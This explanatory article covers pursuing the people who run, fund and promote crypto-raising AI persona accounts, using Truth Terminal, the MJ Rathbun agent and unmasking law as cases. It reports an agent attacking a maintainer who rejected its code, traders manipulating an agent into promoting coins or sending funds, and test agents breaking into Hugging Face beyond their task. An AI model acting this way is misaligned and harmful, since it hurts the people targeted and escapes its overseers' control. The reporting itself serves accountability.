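# Acting against the people behind an AI persona account instead of suspending it

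## AI persona accounts that raise money, and the people around them

An AI persona account is a social media account that speaks as an AI character. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually writes the posts, though a human can step in without readers knowing. Most of these accounts run on an AI agent, a program that uses the model to pursue a goal by taking actions such as posting, making payments or running code. Some accounts raise money by asking followers for donations or promoting a crypto token, which is not unlawful in itself. If the character misleads the people who pay, or its posts break a platform's rules, the platform ordinarily suspends the account.

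A platform, a public authority or an injured person can also pursue the people around the agent. The main one is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and controls its instructions, accounts or keys. Patrons support the agent without running it, either as funders, who give it money or computing power, or as promoters, who publicise it to their audience. Whether any of them are worth pursuing depends a good deal on how the account works and where its money is held.

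### The parts of a persona account

A persona account that handles money has four parts: a language model, the software that runs it, a posting account and a wallet. Operators rarely write the software themselves. Instead, they configure an agent framework, which is reusable and often open-source code for building agents. *Eliza* (Walters, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular one. The operator writes a character file that specifies the character's backstory, manner of speaking, posting style and model provider. A core program loads the file, sends incoming messages to the model and carries out the actions the model returns. Small add-ons connect the program to X, Discord or Telegram, and others let it trade, take payments or issue tokens. Walters and colleagues stress that all of this is ordinary code under the user's full control.

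The model normally runs on the servers of a model vendor, which charges for each call and logs it against a customer account. In the setup guide from Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase launched, the parts of an agent are only loosely connected. One settings file contains the credentials for the wallet service and, on a separate line, a key for OpenAI's models, while the character is in another file. Operators can also combine or swap these parts. OpenSea's *Set up an onchain agent* lists one provider whose single key covers both wallet and model, and another whose key gives access to more than 100 models from different companies.

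A crypto wallet consists of an address, which anyone can see and pay into, and a secret key, which authorises payments out. Whoever has a copy of the key controls the money. Even when a program signs the payments, a human can usually sign them too, unless the operator has locked the key inside sealed hardware. Promotional writing tends to credit the character with the wallet. *AI agents*, a page on ethereum.org, presents a virtual influencer called Luna as a fully autonomous entertainer who controls her own wallet, which at most describes which program signs the payments.

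The same caution applies to the word "autonomous". *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics* (2025) prints the standing instructions that its researchers gave to a crypto persona. The agent is told to trade, manage its social media presence and "launch your own token". The instructions also include a line that a person wrote and could have written differently: "You are autonomous and will always need to make your own decisions."

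### How the money comes in

Gifts are the simplest source of money. The account posts its wallet address, and followers send crypto to it. In the best-known case, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to the account Truth Terminal in 2024. The analytics company Arkham (2024) shows that the account had posted its address in a reply.

Memecoins can bring in far more. A memecoin is a crypto token whose price depends on attention rather than on a business or an asset. Axios' *Meme coins with AI, explained* (2025) describes how a chatbot character that never stops posting and answers its fans in real time keeps its central joke in people's minds, which makes the coin worth more. In January 2025 the coins attached to AI agents had a combined market value of $16.6 billion. That figure is the price multiplied by the number of tokens, and nobody could have taken out close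 to that much cash. Still, an operator who holds the token can sell some of it as the price rises, and some launch services also pay a token's creator a share of the fees on other people's trades.

An AI persona account can promote a coin that other people created. Traders based a coin called GOAT on Truth Terminal's posts and persuaded the agent to endorse it, after which its market value rose from $4,000 to $19 million, according to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. When an agent issues a token itself, software can do nearly all the work. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, point to a ready-made "Token Launcher" agent in the Eliza family that issues memecoins and runs viral campaigns for them. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025), a study of the social network Farcaster, covers Clanker,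 a bot that has issued memecoins there since November 2024. The study recorded a 37% jump in users linking a wallet to their profile when the account of Grok, X's chatbot, launched a coin through Clanker in March 2025.

The third source is paid promotion. A token project pays the operator, in money or in its own tokens, to have the character promote the token. Followers usually have no way to see that the endorsement was paid for.

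Operators can also try to promote a token without a popular character, by posting in volume. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 137,485 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found the same token-minting message posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names. The researchers suspect that a small number of operators ran many of the agents. The messages may not have been very persuasive. Crypto-related posts had an average score of 34.3, compared with 96.3 for the rest, although the keyword filter used to identify them also caught posts that only mentioned the platform's name.

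### What suspension removes and what it leaves

Suspension is one of several actions a platform can take. The law professor Eric Goldman sorts them into action on content, action on accounts, reduced visibility, monetary measures and other measures, in a list reproduced by TSPA, an association for people who work in content moderation. X, where many of the crypto personas post, can act against a single post or a whole account, either under its own rules or on a valid legal request, according to its *Our range of enforcement options*. *X Account Suspended*, from the consumer site All About Cookies, states that a permanent suspension hides the account from public view and bars the user from opening others.

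Suspension is a serious loss for an account that depends on attention. The account loses its audience, stops appearing in the platform's search results, and no longer connects the character's name to its followers. If Axios is right about what gives a memecoin its value, the coin's price should fall too. Platforms can also suspend accounts quickly and in bulk, because they don't need to go to court or know the operator's name. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a single campaign against automated replies (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026).

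Suspending the account changes nothing outside the platform. The funds remain in the wallet and the token continues to trade. The character file is still on the operator's machine, and the model vendor still processes the operator's requests. With a framework like Eliza, the operator can connect the same character to Telegram or to a new X account and continue with whichever followers find it.

X's *Ban evasion policy* (2020) forbids a suspended user from opening a replacement account or having somebody else run an account for the same persona. After a permanent suspension for severe violations, X also reserves the right to suspend other accounts it believes the same holder operates. Suspension therefore already acts against the person to a small extent, but only on X and only where X can recognise them. Even on X, suspended users can keep full use of X Money, its payment service, which X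 says it restricts only when the suspension is for child safety or violent and hateful entities.

### The case for pursuing people, and the first objection

A court can order the human operator, but not the persona, to switch the agent off, hand over keys and pay people back, and can punish a refusal. A fine or conviction might also deter the next operator, who loses nothing when someone else's persona is suspended.

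The case for acting against operators is also stronger when a few people run many accounts. If a handful of people ran the 136 names on Moltbook, a platform that wanted to suspend them would have to find all 136 accounts, and then their replacements. Orders against those people would cover all their names, including any that nobody had spotted.

Acting against the operator may fail because no one can find them or because they cannot stop the agent. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) studied who launched tokens on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a memecoin, between January 2024 and April 2026. It had to count wallets, because blockchain records do not reveal whether a wallet belongs to a person, an organisation or an automated agent. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a decentralised system may have no party that can suspend an agent or reverse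 its payments. They ask "who is the operator?" when an agent finances and deploys services by itself, and they think it unclear whom the law would reach if no human directs its transactions.

Finding the operator is probably the more common of the objection's two difficulties today. Agents that nobody can switch off are possible, but an ordinary agent runs on a server that someone controls. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites work by Mafrur, who studied what AI tokens are used for and concluded that most of the projects compute off the blockchain and use the chain mainly for coordination and payment. That work covers AI token projects in general, so it is only indirect evidence about persona accounts.

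### Who can act

Five kinds of enforcer matter here. Their exact powers differ from country to country, but the broad division is fairly stable.

| Enforcer | What it can do | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Remove posts, reduce their reach, suspend the account and others it links to the same holder | Its power ends at its own service |
| Regulator, such as a securities or consumer protection agency | Demand documents and testimony, seek court orders, penalties and repayment | It must show a breach of a law within its remit, often across borders |
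| Prosecutor | Search premises and devices, seize assets, bring charges that can end in prison | Criminal cases carry the highest standard of proof |
| Private claimant, such as a donor or token buyer | Sue for losses, ask a court for an unmasking order or for an order freezing assets | Litigation costs a lot, and each buyer may have lost little |
| Model vendor | Close the customer account and search its own logs | The operator can switch to another vendor or run an open model |

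An unmasking order makes a platform or other company disclose who is behind an account. Such orders matter because the regulator and the prosecutor, who have the heavier powers, often don't know who the operator is. The companies may hold records that lead to the name, such as a billing address or the phone number behind a login. The platform and the model vendor can act within hours without proving anything in court, but they cannot reach the operator's crypto wallet or send anyone to prison. A case against an operator is therefore likely to involve at least two of the five parties in the table.

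### What cryptocurrency changes

If a persona took donations through a bank, much of this would be routine, because the bank would know who its customer was and an authority could have the account frozen and sometimes the payments reversed. Marino and Juels explain why each of these steps fails with crypto.

The first property is sovereignty. Governments can instruct the institutions that hold ordinary money, but a blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, and no single one of them can block a payment or freeze an address. The second property is immutability. Once the computers agree to record a transaction, nobody can erase it. Smart contracts are programs stored on the blockchain that move funds automatically, and even the person who wrote one generally cannot change or delete it. The third property is pseudonymity. Balances belong to stable, public addresses,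 and nothing on the ledger connects those addresses to a legal identity.

The central scenario in Marino and Juels's position paper, an agent that launches a pyramid scheme nobody can dismantle, is hypothetical. The real incidents they report are smaller. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000. These were mistakes and thefts, so they are weak evidence of how a determined operator would fare against a prosecutor. They do show how much money can leave an agent's wallet in one step, with no bank to reverse the transfer.

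Sovereignty and immutability make the person behind the account more worth pursuing, because if no bank can return a donor's money, only the holder of the key can. But pseudonymity also makes that person harder to find. Even an operator who obeys a court usually cannot recall a token that strangers are already trading, though they can silence the character and repay what is left in the wallet.

Some companies that handle crypto can still identify its owners or stop it from moving. In many countries, exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money must verify their customers' identities. Companies that offer custodial wallets hold their customers' secret keys, so they can block withdrawals. Issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them at particular addresses. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, two of the main issuers, already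 do this in response to sanctions requests. They also find that new payment systems for agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, so an agent that pays its own bills may well hold the kind of crypto that is easiest to freeze.

Operators can try to avoid these points. Marino and Juels list exchanges with lax identity checks, less strict stablecoins, and mixers, which blend many people's funds to hide where each payment came from. They also accept that the open ledger can itself undo pseudonymity. This matters more for a fundraising persona than for a money launderer, because a persona that wants gifts has to publish its address. An investigator can start from that address and follow every payment out of it. The trail shows only wallets, not names, until the money reaches a company that has checked its customer's identity, and a careful operator may be able to delay that for a long time.

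## Sorting out who runs, funds and promotes an agent

Before choosing whom to pursue, an enforcer needs to list everyone connected to the agent. It can then ask what each person could control, what they knew and what they gained.

The first question is who controls the agent, because a court order is only useful against someone who can carry it out. Control usually has several parts. One person may hold the login for the posting account while another pays for the server and a third has the wallet key, so the enforcer has to ask about each part separately. It also helps to ask who can stop the agent as well as who directs it, since someone who never writes a post may still be able to delete one.

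The enforcer should establish when each person learned the relevant facts. A promoter who praises a coin on Thursday and learns on Friday that the operator plans to sell is in a different position from one who knew all along. The enforcer should also establish what each person gained, which shows who has money to give back and sometimes why they took part. It should separate cash from unsold tokens and allow for unsolicited gifts, because holding a large amount of a coin doesn't prove a deal with its creator.

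Most early evidence about who runs, funds and promotes an agent comes from what people say about their own roles. Someone's admission that they held a key is usually better evidence than their denial that they used it, because the admission can harm them.

### The roles

The people behind an agent have different roles, and one person can have several. Besides the operator, there may be funders and promoters. Funders may have no say over the agent once they have paid. Paid promoters receive money, tokens or some other benefit for publicising the agent. Unpaid promoters still profit from a price rise if they already own the agent's coin.

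The token creator issues, or "mints", the coin and may be the operator, a fan or a stranger. A framework maker usually cannot see or stop what others build with its software, which complicates liability. A model vendor can cut off a customer, but a company that only publishes a model for download cannot stop people from using their copies.

### Truth Terminal and the grant

Truth Terminal, the account that Marc Andreessen sent $50,000, is a good test case for the method because its operator is named and several people around it have made public statements. No authority appears to have found wrongdoing by any of them.

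In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, a web designer in New Zealand, launched Infinite Backrooms, a website where two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model talked to each other endlessly. Their conversations produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet. Ayrey then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 70b, an open model from Meta, on material of his own. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, describes this material as about 500 of the most bizarre conversations plus a paper Ayrey had written about the religion. In a profile of Ayrey for Pirate Wires (2025), Blake Dodge reports instead that he wanted a clone of himself, and that a coding error filled the training data with occasions when Claude had refused his requests. Either way Ayrey supplied the data, so he shaped the character even if he didn't foresee how it would turn out.

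The account began posting on X on 17 June 2024. Ayrey had given the model a simulated command line, where it could type a command to publish a post.

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, was among the first few dozen followers of @truth_terminal. On 8 July he posted "FREE @truth_terminal" and began publicly discussing money with the account. Its wish list included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings", $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, and a stipend for its creator. *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (Protos) dates his payment to 9 July. *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* (Ettinger) gives the amount as 0.86643115 bitcoin.

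The model could not have collected this money alone. *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, published by the Argentine news site MDZ, reports that the model made up an address when Andreessen asked for one, and Ayrey had to provide a real wallet. Better evidence is that Ayrey himself confirmed in July of that year that he had created the wallet, as DL News reported in *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet then moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. This is common and doesn't suggest anything improper, but an enforcer would want to know who authorised the transfers.

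In October Andreessen described the payment as a "no-string-attached unconditional research grant" to the account "and its creator @AndyAyrey". If there were no strings, he had no control over the money after he sent it. By naming Ayrey, he also acknowledged that a person was behind the account, even though the two sides had joked about setting an AI free.

It is less clear what Andreessen knew about a token. *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (Walker, 2024), written the day after the grant, presented a memecoin in its headline as one of the grant's purposes. Squiffs quotes the account pitching Andreessen a token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy, so he had reason to know that a token was among the account's ideas. But GOAT did not exist for another three months, and the account did not make it. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and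 Andreessen, 2024), the page for an episode of their podcast, credits the grant with sparking the account's ambition to launch a token, but the pitch Squiffs quotes suggests the ambition came before the money. Whether a gift like this could create any liability is a separate legal question.

### The GOAT token

According to the LessWrong reconstruction, the account posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus at 10:11 pm on 10 October 2024. Sixty-six minutes later, a crypto enthusiast on X linked a newly created coin of nearly the same name, GOAT, to the account. Ayrey asked Truth Terminal at 1:16 am whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any, and at 1:28 am it confirmed the endorsement.

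The coin's creator remains anonymous. Ayrey denied that he or the bot had made it: "Someone else did and tagged ToT which then endorsed it." Andreessen said he had nothing to do with GOAT and owned none. An outsider can't fully check a denial like that from the blockchain, but none of the accounts of the episode contradicts it.

Reports disagree about what set off the endorsement. Burt Helm writes in The Information that the bot promoted the coin without any prompting from Ayrey, and Blockworks, in *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, calls it an "apparently independent choice". Squiffs instead credits the traders who coaxed the account. Helm's version is hard to reconcile with the timeline, in which Ayrey's question comes 12 minutes before the answer. But Ayrey asked a question rather than giving an instruction, and other people were already sending the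 model messages about the coin. The timeline shows that Ayrey knew about GOAT within about two hours of that first link, but it is weaker evidence that Ayrey steered the bot.

He also saw the messages' effect on the model, writing that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling." He meant that every likely continuation promoted a coin. He added that he would have to rethink how mentions of the account worked, which he, unlike the traders, could change.

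Control over those posts was potentially worth a lot to anyone holding a coin the account might endorse. On 21 October the account briefly endorsed another token, $Russell, and the token's price rose 30% within hours, according to the reconstruction. GOAT rose so quickly that reports only days apart give very different values for it.

| Date | Market value of GOAT | Truth Terminal's crypto holdings |
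|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2024 | Over $150 million (Protos) | |
| 15 October | Over $225 million (Protos) | About $300,000, according to an X user whom Ettinger quotes |
| 16 October | Over $250 million (Ettinger) | Just under $500,000 (Ettinger) |
| 17 October | $278 million, hours after a high of $300 million (DL News) | |
| Within 10 days of launch | Over $500 million (The Information) | |
| Later peak | $1.3 billion (Dodge) | |

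The bot held only a small share of GOAT tokens, but some early posters mistook the token's total market value for the bot's holdings and suggested the AI was worth $150 million.

### How autonomous was the account?

Horowitz and Andreessen call Truth Terminal an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently. Protos regards the autonomy as a joke that both men played up for an audience. Ayrey's own statements are more useful than either account, though they aren't entirely consistent.

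In July 2024, Walker reported that Ayrey acknowledged acting as a curator who prompted the model and then posted its output. By October, Ayrey was describing a more hands-off role. Ettinger reported that he had the logins for the X account and watched it in real time but did not post to it. Ayrey told people that he monitored the posts in case he had to "stop it from saying something racist", and that he had deleted only two, both showing the original goatse image. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* carried a translation of a statement on X in which he maintained that the bot had written all its own tweets and that he had not put information into its prompts.

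He sounded more involved in a later interview with Zarinah Agnew, research director of the non-profit CIP, titled *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions," he said. A branch is one of several continuations the model might write from the same starting point. In 2025 he told Dodge about a filter that reduced the bot's contact with crypto promoters, and mentioned "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

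These statements may all be true. The set-up could have changed between July and October, from copying posts across by hand to letting the program publish them. The model could also have written every word even if a person chose among its continuations, just as a newspaper editor chooses letters without writing them. Ayrey's remark to Agnew doesn't make clear whether he was choosing posts for X or exploring the model in private. The server logs and X's own records could show how each post was published, which press coverage cannot do.

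Much of this dispute doesn't affect the question of control. Ayrey deleted posts twice, so he could also have deleted the GOAT endorsement, whoever or whatever had prompted it. This doesn't show that he had a duty to, but he could have obeyed an order to stop the account from promoting a token. The dispute matters more for what he knew, because a person who picks each post has seen it, while a person who monitors a feed may miss one.

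Other people had some influence too. Traders could sway the model with messages, and Dodge reports that it once posted about a token after somebody threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey says a hacker in Australia also broke in and was "rugging people", slang for promoting a coin and leaving its buyers with the losses. An enforcer would have to work out which posts and payments date from the break-in before holding Ayrey responsible for them.

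X could have suspended the account without settling any of this. A suspension stops the posts whether Ayrey, a hacker or a crowd of traders is behind them, but it cannot establish who owes anybody money.

### Who held the money

Ayrey said in October 2024 that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet. That month he also said he would add a connection to let the bot check its balance, which implies that it could not yet do so. He said he would leave the bot's token holdings alone until there was a transparent process for governing them, and he planned to move the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity.

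He also disclosed that other people had given him 1.25 million GOAT, some of which he passed on to friends and AI researchers. He said he had not traded since the hype began because he knew too much about how the system worked for that to be fair. Others could check these claims against blockchain records only if he identified all his wallets.

The bot's holdings grew mainly because strangers added to them. According to Dodge, fans and scammers made thousands of coins in its honour and sent it tokens, hoping the attention would raise the price. This worked for Fartcoin, whose market value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. CryptoRank put the bot's portfolio at $43 million, spread across more than 500 donated tokens, most of which nobody could sell in quantity without sharply lowering the price. Someone who sends tokens hoping for a mention is trying to buy promotion, but the recipient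 may not have agreed to anything. An enforcer would need evidence of a bargain, such as messages or a pattern of endorsements following payments.

Ayrey eventually sold some of the holdings. A human negotiated the terms of the sale, regardless of what the persona may have posted about its wealth. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, reports a private sale of the bot's Fartcoin on condition that the buyer hold the tokens "responsibly".

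In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation through which, in Dodge's description, the AI can enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. This adds the custodians to the list of people involved. A custodian who signs for the foundation may be able to obey an order about its assets, even without having used the X account. An enforcer would look first for the people who sign and those who hold the keys, although Dodge presents the foundation as a step towards legal personhood for the AI.

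As of 2026, public statements do not make clear whether Ayrey has handed every key to the foundation, or who its custodians are now. MDZ reports that the AI has earned $66 million that it cannot spend, but the figure has no first-hand confirmation and may be another paper valuation. An enforcer starting today would have to ask the foundation for its governing documents and a list of its wallets, and could not assume that the arrangements of October 2024 still hold.

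### The result

| Person and role | Control | Knowledge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Ayrey, operator | Trained the model, held the X logins, could delete posts, and managed the wallets in 2024 | Knew of GOAT within about two hours and saw the model promoting coins | Received 1.25 million GOAT from others and gave some away. Managed the bot's larger holdings, which is not the same as owning them |
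| Marc Andreessen, funder and unpaid promoter of the account | None shown after the gift | Knew Ayrey was behind the account and had reason to know it talked about a token. No sign that he knew of GOAT before its launch | Says he owned no GOAT |
| GOAT's creator, unidentified | Launched the token. None shown over the account | Probably followed the account's posts, given the name and timing | Unknown |
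| Traders and token donors | Could send the account messages and tokens | Many hoped that a mention would raise the price | Varied with when they bought and sold |
| The foundation's custodians, from January 2025 | Help it make contracts. Their hold over the wallets is unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta, publisher of the base model | None shown over Ayrey's copy | None shown | None shown |

The table lists no separate framework maker, because Ayrey built the link between the model and X himself. It also lists no vendor serving the finished model, because he built that model on an open one. Anthropic supplied the Claude models whose conversations went into the training data, but that gave it no evident way to switch Truth Terminal off.

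Andreessen was the most famous person involved, and many headlines led with him. An order against him in October 2024 would not have changed the account, because he had no login or key and had already sent the bitcoin. His attention had helped the account find an audience, but he couldn't undo that. The person who minted GOAT started the trading but could not be named. That left Ayrey, who was much less famous but had far more to do with what the account posted and held.

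An enforcer who started with the biggest name would have focused on the wrong person. It could have corrected that mistake fairly easily here, because Ayrey had already said publicly that he controlled the account. With most pseudonymous accounts, it would start without knowing the operator's name.

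## Connecting a pseudonymous account to a person

An investigator who starts with only a persona account has to trace its posts to a person. The posts lead to an account at some company, such as X or a crypto exchange, and that company's records may lead to a name. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this link from an AI's action to a human principal "thin" identity. Whether that human is liable is a separate question, but a court can't usefully consider it until there is someone to name.

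Investigators usually start with public information because it is free and requires no permission. They then move to companies' private records, which generally require a subpoena, a warrant or a court order to obtain.

### Public statements

Some operators say who they are, as Andy Ayrey did with Truth Terminal. Others leave clues in old posts, public code or the persona's website. This evidence is limited to what the operator made public, and some of it may be false. A case from February 2026 shows how much it can reveal when the operator doesn't want to give a name.

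Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) recounts that an account called @crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the library on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The AI agent behind the account, which went by MJ Rathbun and ran on the open-source framework OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The agent wasn't raising money, but finding its operator posed the same problem.

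Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reported soon afterwards that the account was still active and nobody had claimed it. He asked for help analysing its activity, and a reader showed him how to extract the data from GitHub. In a later instalment on The Shamblog, he reported that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is decent evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show who owned the software. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which can sometimes suggest a time zone, but he thought the plot reflected when American users were online because the agent was mostly responding to other people.

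He then invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To prove ownership, they would send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a good test because a stranger cannot post from those accounts.

The agent's operator came forward without giving a name. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's post about what he had learned. The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, run on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They had used models from several vendors, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

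Shambaugh therefore had a partial confession but did not know who had written it. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author evidently controlled the blog. But the account of how closely anyone supervised the agent came from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

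Shambaugh thought that opportunistic outsiders had probably made the RATHBUN crypto coin, which appeared an hour or two after the story spread online. An investigator might otherwise have assumed that the operator's motive was to profit from it. The GOAT coin supports his caution, since by Ayrey's account a stranger created it.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the GitHub account is no longer active. GitHub could have suspended the account on the first day without learning anything about the operator.

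### Platform sign-up and login records

The company that hosts the account often has better evidence of who is behind it than the public does. X or GitHub may hold an email address, a phone number, and payment details for a subscription, along with login times and IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections).

Under the US Stored Communications Act, the authorities can get these basic records with a subpoena, but they generally need a judge's warrant for the contents of private messages. The same law bars platforms from giving message contents to private claimants, though it lets them disclose the basic records. A donor or token buyer would normally sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the platform.

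The records may not contain a verified name. An email address leads to an email provider, and an IP address leads to an internet provider or a hosting company, so the first disclosure often only tells the investigator whom to ask next. Each request takes time, and the next company may have deleted its logs by then. Even if every request succeeds, the last company may identify only the person who pays for an internet connection, which a family or an office may share.

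Suspending an account can make its operator harder to identify, because it warns them that somebody is looking and they may then wipe a server or empty a wallet. An enforcer that wants to act against the operator as well as the account should have the platform preserve its records before the account is suspended. US authorities can require this for 90 days at a time while they prepare a formal demand. Similarly, Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, to keep a public record.

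### What courts ask before they unmask someone

Private claimants depend on unmasking orders, and courts don't grant them automatically. People who criticise an employer or a politician may stay silent if anyone who files a lawsuit can expose them. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Some claimants also want the name only so they can sack or harass the speaker, and a court that later rejects their claim can't restore the speaker's anonymity.

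US courts have no single test. Many borrow from *Dendrite v. Doe*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2001. Dendrite, a software company, wanted Yahoo to identify people who had criticised it on a message board. The court held that a claimant must:

1. try to notify the anonymous speaker, for example by posting on the same message board, and allow time for an objection;
2. identify the exact statements it is suing over;
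3. produce evidence for every element of its claim, enough to succeed if nobody rebutted it;
4. show that the strength of this case and the need for the name outweigh the speaker's right to anonymity.

Dendrite failed at the third step, because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councillor in Delaware wanted the name of someone who had insulted him on a website. The Delaware Supreme Court kept the notice requirement and also required enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a court throws out claims with too little evidence to go to trial. It dropped the separate balancing step because it reasoned that the evidence test already included that balancing. Claimants do not have to prove what they cannot know without the name, such as whether the speaker knew a statement was false. The councillor lost because no reasonable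 reader would have taken the posts as statements of fact.

A person who lost money to a persona account may find these tests easier to meet than an offended politician does, because the posts are public, the blockchain records the payment, and the loss can be calculated. Finding a specific false statement is harder. "This coin is going to the moon" is hype, but "the team has locked its tokens for a year" can be checked. Commercial speech also tends to get less protection, and in 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states suggested that the nature of the speech should guide the choice of test. Few cases have required courts to apply these tests to posts that a model wrote. The operator has anonymity to protect and the model does not, so a court would probably treat the persona much like a pen name.

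Shambaugh, whose follow-up posts mention no lawsuit, might have found it harder. Under either test he would have needed to point to particular false statements of fact, since insults and opinions aren't enough. He did say the agent's writing contained obvious factual errors, so a lawyer would have started with those.

English courts focus on the duty of the company that holds the information. In *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (1973), a drug company knew that somebody was importing a chemical in breach of its patent, and the customs service knew who. The House of Lords ordered customs to disclose the names, reasoning that anyone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, has a duty to help the victim identify the wrongdoer.

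A claimant who wants a Norwich Pharmacal order must show that someone arguably wronged them, that they need the information to act against that person, and that the respondent was mixed up in the wrong and probably has the information. The court then decides whether disclosure is proportionate, taking the unnamed person's privacy into account. A platform that carried the posts or an exchange that received the money may well qualify as a respondent, but a bystander who merely knows the person's identity does not. The claimant usually pays the respondent's costs, which alone may make an order not worth seeking for a buyer who lost £200.

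### Following the money to an exchange

An investigator can also start from the wallet address that a persona publishes for donations. Payments out of the wallet, especially those that end at an exchange, are more useful for identifying the operator than payments in, which anyone can send. The first payment into a new wallet can also help, because somebody had to supply the small amount of currency needed for transaction fees.

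The investigator first works out which addresses belong together. In Bitcoin, a payment that draws on several addresses at once usually means that one person holds all their keys. This inference has known exceptions, so it should count as a lead rather than proof. The investigator then looks for addresses that analytics companies have linked to exchanges. Neither step requires legal process. The exchange holds the customer's name, identity documents, bank details and login records, and it normally requires a subpoena, warrant or court order before releasing them. Since October 2022, English court rules have expressly allowed claimants to serve such requests on companies abroad. This suits crypto cases, though a foreign exchange may still ignore the order.

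The trail ends if the exchange never verified its customer's identity or if the customer lent the account to someone else. It can also end at the wrong person. Ayrey passed on some of his donated GOAT to friends and AI researchers. If one of them had sold the tokens on an exchange, an investigator following the payments would have found the verified name of someone with no control over Truth Terminal. A second link, such as logins to the exchange and the posting account from the same IP address, would make the identification much stronger.

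### Hosting and payment records

An agent that posts all day needs a computer that stays on, and operators often rent one. The platform's login records may show that computer's IP address, which identifies the hosting company. The hosting company's customer account has an email address and a payment method, and a bank card can be traced to a bank that has checked its customer's identity. A company that registered the persona's website address may hold similar details. The same subpoenas and disclosure orders apply to these firms, though getting records from a foreign host may require help from its own country's authorities.

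A prosecutor can also get a warrant to copy the server. The copy may be the best evidence available anywhere in the chain. If the agent uses a settings file like the one in Base's guide, which holds the wallet credentials and the model key together, that file could tie the money and the model account to the same agent. Server logs could also show whether a person approved each post, which outsiders could not establish about Truth Terminal.

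Hosting records identify no one beyond the customer, who may be a reseller or a contractor. If the agent runs on a home computer, there is no hosting customer to find, and the investigator must again ask an internet provider who pays for the connection.

### What the model vendor knows, and the Hugging Face intrusion

The model vendor can tell from its logs which customer sent each request, but it usually doesn't know what the agent went on to do. The people the agent harmed can see its posts and its wallet, but they can't tell from these which vendor to ask or which of that vendor's customers is responsible.

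In July 2026 this split affected a victim with far better records than any token buyer. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company had used to reconstruct what the attacker did. It still didn't know which model had driven the attack, or whether a vendor was hosting that model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this "the victim's view".

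The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not know this either. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged strange activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were taking a test of hacking skill, but nobody connected this to the breach. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they no longer worked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

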